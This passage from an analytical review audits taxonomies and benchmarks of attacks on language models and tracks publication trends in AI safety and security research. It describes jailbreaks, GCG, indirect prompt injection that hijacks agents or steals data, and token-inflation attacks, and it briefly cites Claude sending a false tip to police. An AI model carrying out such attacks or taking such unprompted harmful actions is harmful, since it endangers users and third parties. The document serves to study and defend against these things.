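| System hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 | 68 |
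| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 types, or 74%, although its share of attack groups has fallen since 2023. It would still account for most types without the more debatable entries. If all 77 generation methods were classed as safety bypass, removing them would lower its share to 70%. If all 106 types without a paper were classed as safety bypass, removing those instead would lower it to 68%.

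Researchers tend to divide a subject more finely the more they study it, so a heavily studied goal will have more types. The 74% therefore does not measure danger or how often attacks happen. Similarly, the researchers think service disruption has few types because it has received little attention.

HarmBench tests 18 methods of getting harmful text from a model. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test whether instructions in outside material can hijack an agent. Together, the three cover at most six of the grid's 24 cells. HarmBench covers two of its four cells only partially, and without those two, the total is four. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

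Coverage looks much higher when measured by types instead of cells, because the six cells contain 409 of the 507 types (81%). Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because counting types would give a threat little weight just because researchers had neglected it. That is a good reason, but counting cells gives a cell with one type the same weight as a cell with 125.

The 25% figure also overstates coverage in one respect, because a cell that counts as covered may still have large gaps. The audit gives HarmBench full marks for obfuscation because it has ten methods in that cell, but all ten find their inputs by gradient-based or evolutionary search. None just puts a request into a cipher or a rare language. A model could therefore do well on this part of HarmBench and still fail on the attacks that most people would call obfuscation.

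The finding on service disruption is stronger, because the benchmarks don't measure what these attacks do. In a study that Iyer and colleagues cite, an attack called OverThink made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct, so a judge who read only the answers would miss the attack. A benchmark for such attacks would have to record tokens, delay and cost, and Iyer and colleagues outline one using results from published papers.

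Attacks on model internals are hard to include in a benchmark made up of prompts because they often require white-box access. This gap matters most for open-weight models, where attackers have that access.

In Iyer and colleagues' table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, which contradicts their claim that the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells. HarmBench overlaps with neither, which is probably what they meant.

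### An empty cell that two benchmarks cover

The cell for information exfiltration by indirect injection contains no attack types, yet two benchmarks cover it. An appendix describes such attacks as possible but absent from the collected literature, and gives the example of a poisoned document that makes a model add its system prompt to an answer.

But attacks of this kind have been published. InjecAgent combines 32 data-stealing attacks with 17 ordinary user tasks to produce 544 cases, more than half of the benchmark's 1,054. These cases belong in the cell described as having no published attacks.

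Another appendix explains the discrepancy. The researchers normally placed a benchmark by matching each of its methods to an attack type and using that type's cell. The attacks in the agent benchmarks didn't correspond to individual types, so the researchers placed these benchmarks directly, choosing the column by mechanism and the row by goal. They therefore put data theft through a hidden instruction under exfiltration. But each attack type has only one cell, and they put almost all the types that involve indirect injection under system hijacking, probably because an agent usually has to act, for instance by sending an email, to get the data out.

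The inconsistency doesn't change the audit's main result. If the researchers had also put the two benchmarks' data-stealing cases under system hijacking, coverage would fall from six cells to five (21%). If they had placed the attack types by goal, the empty cell would be filled and coverage would stay at six.

Iyer and colleagues report that 45 of the 49 indirect injection types aim to hijack the system, and they attribute this to how such attacks work. Some of the pattern may instead come from the choice of row, because the grid allows only one cell per type. An attack that hijacks an agent in order to steal data has both goals but can be recorded under only one.

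### How reliable the placements are

Gemini matched about 95% of the attack groups to types by meaning, because the groups' names weren't close enough to a type's name for a direct match. Experts reviewed 200 of these matches and accepted 184 (92%). Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, where they accepted 11 of 15.

The 92.0% depends on how strict the reviewer is. Two experts separately reviewed 115 of the items. One accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other accepted 72%. They mostly disagreed about whether a broad type was good enough when a more specific one existed.

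Iyer and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two coders for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two coders each put attacks into two boxes at random, with three quarters going into the first, they would agree on about 62.5% of the attacks (0.75² + 0.25²). If two careful coders used the boxes in the same proportions and agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

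| Comparison | Items | Same type | Same cell | Same row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 115 | 70.4% (κ = 0.70) | 86.1% (κ = 0.84) | 93.9% |
| Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 63.0% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

For the 507 types, kappa is almost the same as the raw agreement, because two coders choosing among so many types would rarely agree by chance. The agreement figures for cells matter more to the grid and are fairly good, but they may be somewhat too high. Both experts appear to have worked from Gemini's suggested label, which would make them more likely to agree than if they had labelled without it.

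The two models agreed on the row much more often than on the cell, so the attacker's goal is easier to identify than the defence bypassed. Claims about rows, such as that safety bypass dominates, are more reliable than claims about single cells. The experts disagreed most about information disclosure, where they chose different cells for six of 15 items. One dispute was about whether extracting documents from a retrieval system counts as hijacking or exfiltration, which is similar to the problem behind the empty cell.

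The collection of papers is a bigger weakness. The database's owner, Promptfoo, doesn't publish its rules for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the references of an independent survey and found only eight of its 26 relevant attack papers in their collection. The techniques in the other 18 were all in the taxonomy, because papers in the collection cite them. The list of types is therefore probably more complete than the collection, and the paper counts for each type are less reliable than the list.

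### One attack with 29 names

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated method, appears under 11 names in 259. Searching for only one of a method's names will miss papers, and counting each name as a separate attack overstates the number of attacks.

Sixty of the types have the opposite problem of being catch-alls, with at least ten attack groups each, so together they contain at least a quarter of all the groups that the researchers placed. The largest, for small changes to images, has 126 groups. GCG's own type contains 67, many presumably variants of the original method.

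How far to merge similar attacks depends on the purpose. A developer checking whether a model resists GCG may need to test the variants separately, because a fix for one may not stop the others. A historian of the field would probably group them under one heading. The researchers publish the individual records as well as the types, so others can group the attacks differently.

### What the grid leaves out

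The grid has no field for who is behind an attack or what harm they want to do. A jailbreak for phishing emails and a jailbreak for help with a biological weapon go in the same cell if they use the same technique. The grid also has no place for misuse that doesn't require getting past a defence, such as a fraudster's request for a friendly business email. The three-part scheme from 2023 could at least list that email as a threat.

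The grid also leaves out attacks during training. Gemini found 414 types of these in the same papers, and they are in the published data. The boundary isn't entirely consistent, because changing a model's weights is excluded as a training attack, while removing refusals by altering the model's activations as it runs is included as an attack on its internals.

The grid has no separate place for papers about defences either. Its columns list the defence that an attack gets past, but not which safeguards exist, how well they work or what drawbacks they have. Over-refusal appears only when an attacker causes it, as in attacks that trigger a safeguard's false alarms to block other people's requests. Iyer and colleagues put these attacks under service disruption, which suits them better than any category in the schemes discussed so far.

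### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP sort the same attacks

Security teams are more likely to use the schemes of three large organisations. These schemes differ from the grid and from one another in what they classify.

NIST's scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, the main goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its behaviour, obtain private information and enable misuse. It then classifies them by what the attacker has to control, which may be part of the training data, the model itself, outside material that the model reads, or only their own queries. The same attack can appear under several goals, which avoids the problem of the empty cell.

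NIST's "misuse enablement" category covers attacks that get round technical restrictions on a model's use. Vassilev and colleagues don't specify kinds of misuse, because the same techniques can defeat restrictions on many of them. This keeps the scheme short, but the category doesn't distinguish an attack used for fraud from one used for weapons research.

NIST also sorts defences by when they act in a model's life cycle. It has a separate group for measures meant to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, including unlearning and watermarking. The group suits these two practices, which are hard to place by where they act, because both are meant to make a successful attack less useful.

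MITRE ATLAS classifies the stages of an attack by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve, and lists techniques under each tactic. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics in the May 2026 release. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

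The release also has 57 case studies, which list the techniques in each attack in order. An incident in which an injection leads to a jailbreak and then to a theft can therefore be recorded under all three. Not all the cases are crimes. CyberDefenders describes one in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal system.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones. The filter serves a similar purpose to the distinction between observed and anticipated misuse. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so any count of its techniques soon goes out of date.

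OWASP's list ranks the ten most important risks to applications that use language models. According to OWASP (2026), the latest edition compares experts' judgements with thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that experts put prompt injection first, although it wouldn't make the top ten by number of incidents. OWASP says fewer successful injections become public because companies work hard to prevent them.

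That is plausible, but the incident count would look the same if experts overrated the threat. The categories may also contribute to the difference, because prompt injection is a cause and sensitive information disclosure, second on the list, is a result. If an injection leaks customer data, an incident database could easily record only the leak.

The list mixes other kinds of category too. Of the ten entries that SC Media names, misinformation is a harm, data and model poisoning is an attack, and improper output handling is a design fault. This would be a serious flaw in a taxonomy, but it matters less in a list of priorities for developers. "Excessive agency", now third, covers harmful actions by an AI with too many permissions, whether or not anyone tricked it. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would fit there, even though nobody was misusing Claude.

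| | Iyer and colleagues | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by | Target and defence bypassed | Goal, then what the attacker controls | Stage of the attack | Importance |
| Retraining an open-weight model to remove refusals | Out of scope | Fine-tuning circumvention | Jailbreak | No entry of its own |
| Overloading a model | Service disruption | Availability | Impact | Unbounded consumption |
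| Phishing emails from a model without safeguards | No place | No place | Phishing with a language model | No place |

MITRE's ATLAS has the broadest definition of a jailbreak. Its *LLM Jailbreak* category includes changes to a model's weights as well as prompts, and is linked to three tactics: evading defences, gaining privileges, and command and control (communicating with compromised systems). A company that reports "jailbreaks" under this definition may count retrained models that NIST would list separately.

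The schemes also make the lack of benchmarks for service disruption look more serious. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but none of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited tests for it.

### Four papers in one record

None of these schemes covers the harm, the person behind it, the attack and the safeguard together. A joint record can cover all four by giving each one its own field. The table does this for four papers: Marchal and colleagues' study of reported misuse, the paper that introduced the SmoothLLM defence, Zou and colleagues' paper on GCG, and InjecAgent.

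| Field | Marchal and colleagues | SmoothLLM | GCG | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Many kinds, including fraud and influence operations | Harmful answers in general | Harmful answers in general | Unauthorised actions; data theft |
| Who seeks the harm | Varies by case | The user | The user | A third party |
| Safeguard stage | None tested | Input and output | Defeats refusal training, in the weights | None proposed |
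| Technique | Mostly ordinary use of AI tools | Works mainly against added strings | Added string from an automated search | Instructions in material that a tool returns |
| Access needed | Varies by case | Queries only | White-box to find the string; queries to use it | Control of outside material |
| Contribution | Evidence of misuse; taxonomy | Defence | Attack; test requests | Evaluation |

The usual labels don't always fit the grid's fields. "Black-box" and "white-box" don't describe InjecAgent's attacker, who may never send the model a query but controls something it reads. NIST's list of what an attacker controls describes this attacker better. GCG needs two values in the access field, because a string found on an open-weight model may also work on a commercial one.

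Readers can use the record to find which known attacks a defence was designed to stop. For example, a company that uses SmoothLLM would see that the technique field links it to GCG but not to InjecAgent, so the company would need other evidence before relying on SmoothLLM to protect an agent. Separate lists of attacks and defences would include all three papers but would not show how they are related.

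Whether a provider should ban the user over an attack depends on who seeks the harm. In GCG the user seeks it, while in InjecAgent the user is the victim. The record separates these cases, but the grid only implies the difference through its column for indirect injection.

Marchal and colleagues' paper suggests that better jailbreak defences may prevent fairly little of the misuse that gets reported, because most of the cases it covers involved ordinary use of AI tools. This is uncertain, since press reports can miss covert jailbreaks. A funder who wanted to know how much misuse such defences would prevent couldn't use the grid to frame the question, because it has no cell for misuse without circumvention.

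Coders also have more chances to disagree when there are more fields. The experts agreed on the grid's cells 86.1% of the time. If two coders agreed on each field at that rate, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all six fields for only 41% of papers and on any given two fields for 74%. A joint record is therefore more reliable for questions that combine two fields than for questions that need all six.

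## Which categories of research have grown

A category of research can grow quickly while its share of the field shrinks. Suppose that 92 of 100 known attacks aim to get past a model's safety rules, and that a few years later 740 of 1,000 do. There are now eight times as many of these attacks, but their share has fallen from 92% to 74%. The two kinds of growth are related:

growth in number = growth of the whole × growth in share

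In the example, the total number of papers grew tenfold and the category's share of them fell by about a fifth, so the number of papers in the category grew about eightfold. That number matters to someone who plans to read them all. To judge whether researchers are changing their priorities, a reader needs the share and has to know which total it was calculated from.

Four large counts cover this field or a closely related one. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected papers on the limitations of language models, including their security. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified the papers from ten AI conferences. Iyer and colleagues used the dates of the papers behind the grid of targets and defences to track the goals of attacks over time. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted the attack and defence papers that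 16 SoKs cite.

| Count | Material | Dates | Denominator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kostikova and colleagues | 14,648 papers on model limitations | January 2022 to March 2025 | Limitation papers on the preprint server arXiv | Security: about 9% → 11% |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 conference papers | 2020 to 2025 | All accepted papers | Safety: 0.5% → 6.4% |
| Iyer and colleagues | 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers | 2023 to early 2026 | Distinct attacks in each half-year | Safety bypass: 92% → 74%; hijacking of systems and tools: 5% → 16% |
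| Zhang | 1,162 papers cited in 16 SoKs | Mostly 2010 to 2025 | Attack and defence papers together | 644 attack, 518 defence |

Each of these counts is a share of a different total, so safety research's share of the conference programme can be thirteen times as large as before while security's share of the work on model limitations has hardly grown.

### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro collected the main-track papers from seven conferences on machine learning and language processing and three on AI ethics. They used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that treated safety or ethics only as a side issue.

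This left 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase over five years. The conferences grew 2.9-fold, from 6,946 papers to 20,160, so most of the increase came from 13-fold growth in the share of papers about safety. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time.

Within safety research, too, a category's share can fall while its number of papers grows. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, but grew from 19 papers to about 417. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the theory of how rational agents should reason and behave, "almost disappeared", because its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the number of papers went from six to about eight. The 2020 shares are also unreliable because there were only 34 safety papers that year,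 so each one accounts for about three percentage points.

Three groups of subjects (robustness and red teaming, alignment training, and threat modelling and evaluation) together rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%, or from about six papers to about 770. Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking or constraining them. But the groups contain both attacks and safeguards, so the combined figure can't show whether research on attacks or on safeguards grew faster.

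| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The table doesn't show whether more papers are about breaking models or protecting them. It lists 422 papers on red teaming, more than three times the 124 on safeguards, but refusal training is also a safeguard and is presumably counted under alignment training. Adding alignment training to safeguards gives 522 papers. Some alignment training has nothing to do with misuse, so the true number of safeguard papers is somewhere between 124 and 522.

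There may be more research on biological risk than the single paper in the table. The table lists each paper under one main subject, so a paper on a filter that blocks questions about weapons would probably appear under safeguards. The collection also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and developers often publish their tests for dangerous capabilities in company reports. The figures for the rarest subjects mainly show what the big conferences accept.

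The classification is less certain for borderline papers. When a second model repeated the work on a sample, the two models agreed well on which papers to keep as safety or ethics in the first pass (κ = 0.89) but only moderately on which of those to confirm (κ = 0.46). One author then read the papers whose confirmation the models disagreed on and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Errors of this size could change a year's total but could hardly produce a 38-fold rise.

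### Who decides what counts as safety

Silva and Oduro define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They think this narrow definition is wrong, but they chose it because AI companies use something like it to decide which risks require action.

Some critics object that the usual definition of safety leaves out racial harm, and harm to Black people in particular. They draw on the scholar Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. They argue that the definition does the same by classing a possible future disaster for everyone as a catastrophe but documented harm to Black people as bias. Most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold at which discrimination would trigger a response.

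Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's rules, which put most work on social bias in language models under ethics, so it would be surprising to find much of it under safety. They acknowledge the problem and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the classes. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, clearly does, because the rules have already put most papers on bias under ethics.

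More convincing evidence comes from the 254 papers that focus on race. For each one, the model separately recorded whether the abstract describes the racial harm in the language of safety or of ethics. Only three use safety language, alone or alongside ethics language. This supports the claim that researchers rarely describe racial harm as a safety problem, but it doesn't show why. Silva and Oduro trace the pattern to the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. However, 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, so a division of labour between conferences could produce a similar result.

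The criticism matters for research on safeguards even to someone who rejects the theory behind it. Several of the 254 papers found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harm certain users, especially speakers of African American English. Like studies of over-refusal, these papers examine the drawbacks of safeguards, but they are classified as ethics, so someone who searched only safety papers would miss them.

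### Other definitions, other trends

A broader definition of safety research can change the trend as well as the total. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about people losing skills to AI or becoming addicted to it, includes a wider range of threats in its count of safety papers at leading AI conferences. The count rises from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers) to over 2,000 in 2025 (12%).

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth in number |
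|---|---|---|---|
| *Brainrot* | About 600 | Over 2,000 | More than threefold |
| Silva and Oduro | At most 126 | 1,282 | At least tenfold |

The upper limit is 126 because Silva and Oduro's totals leave that many papers for 2021 and 2022 combined. The two counts don't cover exactly the same conferences, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. But a narrow definition would still tend to show faster growth, because work on the dangers of highly capable models was rare in 2022, while a broad definition also includes subjects that researchers had studied for years.

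Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27% of the 1,882 they called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the rest of those safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and uncertainty measurement as safety, so both teams may have applied their own definitions correctly.

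When safety is defined even more widely, misuse makes up little of the research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and ended up with 383 papers. The largest group is about noise and outliers in data, such as wrong labels or corrupted images. Deliberate attacks are among the less common of the eight risks the review lists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend their wide definition by arguing that a focus on existential risk drives away people who work on safety for other reasons. Like Silva and Oduro, they object to a narrow definition, but they mainly want to include ordinary engineering problems.

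Search terms cause similar problems. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that publications on automated red teaming roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, despite a fall to 1,352 in 2025. Its count for 2025 alone is over three times the number of red teaming papers that Silva and Oduro found across six years. The review's keywords include "hate speech detection", "profanity" and "AI security", so it presumably picked up many papers that don't test a language model. Other false matches probably come from research that uses language models as tools for security work, such as finding or repairing bugs in other software. Such research made up almost half of the papers that Evertz and colleagues examined. The drop in 2025 may only mean that the databases had not yet added all of that year's papers.

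### A rise of 163% or of two percentage points

Kostikova and colleagues found that security's share of language-model papers on arXiv rose by 163% in 2023, but its share of papers on language models' limitations rose only from about 9% to 11% over the whole study period.

The collection began with almost 250,000 papers, of which 64,110 had a relevant keyword in the title or abstract. A Llama model scored each of these abstracts from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of language models, and the final collection contains the 14,648 papers that scored at least 3.

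The two figures differ because research on limitations of every kind was growing, from about 10% of language-model papers in early 2022 to about a third by early 2025. Security rose from 9% to 11% of that research, so its share of all language-model papers roughly quadrupled, from about 0.9% to 3.7%. The growth of limitation research in general accounts for a factor of about 3.3, and security's larger share of it for a factor of only about 1.2. These figures are rounded, but they show that most of the growth was not specific to security.

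Even the small increase depends partly on how the researchers grouped the papers. They used two methods. The first, HDBSCAN, places each paper in at most one topic, based on how similar the texts are. With the second, LlooM, a language model decides for each topic whether a paper belongs to it, and papers on arXiv ended up with 1.8 topics on average. To compare a topic from one method with the closest topic from the other, Kostikova and colleagues divided the number of papers in both by the number in either:

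overlap = papers in both topics / papers in at least one of them

If two topics have 100 papers each and share 40, the overlap is 40 / 160, or 0.25. On arXiv, the average overlap was only 0.20 to 0.24, depending on which method's topics the comparison started from. A second measure, which compares the groupings as a whole, was 0.22, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

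The two methods overlap more on security than on most topics, at above 0.4. Both show it rising on arXiv, and their quarterly figures move together fairly closely (a correlation of 0.78), but the rise is statistically significant only with LlooM. The methods also disagree about the topic's size, since HDBSCAN combines security with privacy and some work on trustworthiness, for a total of 15.9% of limitation papers. In the smaller collection of papers from language-processing conferences and one machine learning conference, LlooM shows a rise that isn't significant and HDBSCAN shows none. It seems safe to say that security's share of limitation research on arXiv rose, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

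The collection probably misses some security research, including jailbreak papers listed only in arXiv's cryptography and security category, because Kostikova and colleagues searched four other categories. Their scoring may also favour attack papers over defence papers. A paper that mentions a limitation only briefly to justify a new method scores 2 and is excluded. A jailbreak paper's abstract usually discusses a model's weakness throughout, while an abstract about a new filter may mention jailbreaks in one sentence and then describe the filter.

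### From jailbreaks to hijacked agents

In papers from the second half of 2023, 92% of the attacks that Iyer and colleagues found were meant to get forbidden output from a model. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 74%, while the share meant to make a system or tool do something for the attacker had risen from 5% to 16%.

| | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
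| Papers that mention attacks | 42 | 259 |
| Mentions of attacks | 253 | 1,752 |
| Mentions that present an attack as new | 68 | 357 |
| Safety bypass, share of distinct attacks | 92% | 74% |
| Hijacking of systems and tools, share of distinct attacks | 5% | 16% |

Both categories grew, so research on jailbreaks did not decline. Mentions of attacks grew almost sevenfold. If the number of distinct attacks grew at the same rate, there were about 5.6 times as many attacks on safety rules as before and about 22 times as many hijacking attacks. The true factors are probably lower because many mentions refer to the same well-known attacks.

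Safety bypass also has a larger share when mentions are counted, at 84% over the whole period, probably because so many papers cite the same few jailbreak methods, such as GCG. The 74% figure is a better guide to the variety of attacks, while the 84% figure better reflects what researchers keep returning to.

The figures for 2026 call for caution. Iyer and colleagues accessed the database on 10 April 2026, so their count for the first half of the year covers little more than three months. Yet it is higher than the count for the whole of the previous half-year, which was 182 papers. Research may have accelerated, or the database's owner, Promptfoo, may have become quicker at adding new papers. Promptfoo doesn't publish its rules for including papers, so nobody outside the company can tell.

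The shares are more reliable than the totals, because adding papers faster wouldn't change them if the mix stayed the same. But they would change if Promptfoo became more interested in agents. Such selection could have a large effect, since the independent check described earlier found only eight of 26 relevant papers in the database. Coding errors are a smaller worry, because two different models usually agreed on an attack's goal.

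A count from a neighbouring field also shows growth. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that a large model controls, lists one attack from 2022, one from 2023, five from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. The numbers are small, but they come from a separate collection, so the shift towards agents is less likely to be only a quirk of one database.

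### Are there more attack papers than defence papers?

Zhang argues that AI security research pays too much attention to attacks. The 16 SoKs cite 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. Each paper has one label, for its dominant contribution. The counts exclude benchmarks, surveys and papers with no dominant contribution, so a paper that combines an attack, a filter and a test might count as an attack paper, a defence paper or neither.

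The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which SoKs are in the sample. One SoK, about attacks on classifiers that the attacker can only query, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, about certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Certified robustness is a family of mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's decision. Before Zhang removed papers that several SoKs cite, the totals were 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Without the first SoK the ratio would be 1.10, and without the second it would be 1.92.

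Eleven of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defences, so a single outlier doesn't explain the imbalance. But few of them concern language models. Most deal with subjects such as speech recognition, facial recognition or training on data spread over many devices. For language models, the 21 other surveys that Zhang examined are more useful. Four of them, including the 2024 jailbreak survey by Yi and colleagues, cover attacks on these models and safeguards against them. Together the four cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, counting a paper once for each survey that cites it. Two of the four came out in 2026 and are about jailbreaking, but one cites 25 attack papers and 31 defence papers, while the other cites 41 and 8. Such a large difference must come mostly from choices made in compiling each survey.

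Zhang also reports an average ratio of attacks to defences of 2.15 across the 15 surveys that allow a comparison. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites four attacks per defence and another cites four defences per attack, the average ratio is 2.125, even though the two surveys balance out. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68.

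Two reviews that extend into 2026 offer a further comparison.

| Collection | Attack | Defence | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 SoKs on AI security | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Four surveys on language models | 156 | 86 | 1.8 |
| Jailbreaks, to August 2026: candidates | 271 | 88 | 3.1 |
| Jailbreaks, to August 2026: after screening | 116 | 63 | 1.8 |
| Robots and similar agents, to 15 August 2026 | 58 | 61 | 0.95 |

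The two rows on jailbreaks come from Mia and colleagues, who kept 43% of the attacks they had found but 72% of the defences. This screening alone reduced the ratio of attacks to defences from 3.1 to 1.8. For robots, defences outnumbered attacks in 2025 (27 to 21), but the reverse was true in the part of 2026 that the review covers (30 attacks to 23 defences). Attacks probably outnumber defences in research on jailbreaks, by less than two to one, but not in every branch of AI security.

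Among the papers the SoKs cite, security conferences published 2.1 attacks for every defence, and AI conferences published 1.12. The ratio is 3.5 at USENIX Security and 3.0 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. At four large machine learning and AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, defences slightly outnumber attacks. The computer vision conference CVPR is an exception among AI conferences, with 4.6 attacks per defence.

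Zhang takes this as a sign that security reviewers favour attacks. That may be right, but the topics of the SoKs could also explain part of the pattern. Work on certified robustness is mathematical and tends to go to machine learning conferences, so a single SoK on that topic, with 162 defence papers, could account for much of those conferences' apparent openness to defence.

Attacks might be easier to publish than defences. An attack paper has to show only one failure on one version of one model, while a defence paper has to show that the defence works against many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, and that the model remains useful. Researchers can also get a new paper by trying an old attack on a new model. A newly discovered weakness remains a finding even after someone fixes it, whereas a defence can look like a temporary repair that the next paper will break. Finally, a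 university team can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but a defence may require hardware or product changes that only a company can make.

These explanations are plausible, and the difference in the standard of proof seems the strongest, because it follows from the kind of claim each paper makes. Zhang's counts don't test any of them. That would require data on rejected papers, for example on whether reviewers turn down defence papers more often than attack papers of similar quality.

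**A young field may need more attack papers than defence papers**, because researchers can't build good defences against threats they don't understand. Premature defences could even do harm by giving false confidence. Zhang takes this objection seriously but replies that some areas, such as membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data), are no longer young. The gap also widened between 2017 and 2022, when a temporary imbalance should have been shrinking.

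The second part of this reply relies on the number of papers when the share is what matters. If a field has 124 attack papers and 100 defence papers, and both grow fivefold, the gap widens from 24 papers to 120 but the ratio stays the same. To answer the objection, Zhang would have to show that the ratio had not fallen. The first part is better, but it supports more work on defences only in areas where the main threats are well known. Jailbreaking may now be one of those areas, but attacks on agents probably aren't, because the number of techniques is still growing quickly.

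Another objection is that the world needs to use existing defences better rather than produce more papers about them. Many published defences slow a model down, make it less useful or don't fit into real products. Zhang accepts much of this objection and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. Counting papers can't measure this kind of progress, so a field could improve its defences considerably without its ratio changing.

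### Did the spread of capable models cause the growth?

The obvious explanation for this growth is that language models became capable and popular, which gave criminals more to exploit and researchers more to study. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years.

The timing of this growth fits the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by GPT-4 and Meta's first LLaMA model in early 2023. Kostikova and colleagues found a change around the second quarter of 2023. Before then, most topics had fewer than 100 arXiv papers, and their shares fluctuated. Afterwards, security, alignment and hallucination (models stating falsehoods) rose sharply and then levelled off. Silva and Oduro found the largest proportional increase a little later, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Conferences accept papers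 months after the work is done, so this increase also fits research that began in 2023.

But several other things happened at the same time. Silva and Oduro link the same turning point to AI safety's growing institutional influence in 2023. LLaMA gave many researchers access to the weights of a strong model, so white-box attacks became possible outside the big companies. That summer, Zou and colleagues published the GCG attack, which hundreds of later papers mention. Each could have increased the number of attack papers even if the public had ignored chatbots, although none is fully independent of the models' success.

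Some of the growth began earlier. In Zhang's data, attack papers begin to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find that safety publications increased from the same year. The ten conferences also almost tripled in size between 2020 and 2025, so a subject that kept the same share of papers would have nearly three times as many.

Changes in the mix of subjects are a better test of why research has grown than the total, because different explanations predict different mixes. Work on bias fell from a peak near 25% of limitation papers on arXiv to about 13%. If popularity alone drove research, that share should have risen, since biased models were reaching far more people. New model abilities explain the mix better. Papers on problems with models that handle images became more common as such models appeared, and these problems have been the leading limitation topic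 in computer vision since early 2023. Work on tool hijacking, which is possible only when a model has tools, also gained share as developers gave models more of them.

This is fairly good evidence that new abilities influenced which attacks researchers studied, but weaker evidence about why research as a whole grew, because funding and public alarm may have grown along with those abilities.

The available data leave three gaps, and they don't all distort the picture in the same direction.

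| Gap | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Citation lag | Makes recent research look smaller than it is |
| Unpublished defences in industry | Makes defence work look smaller than it is |
| Choice of papers in a database | Unknown |

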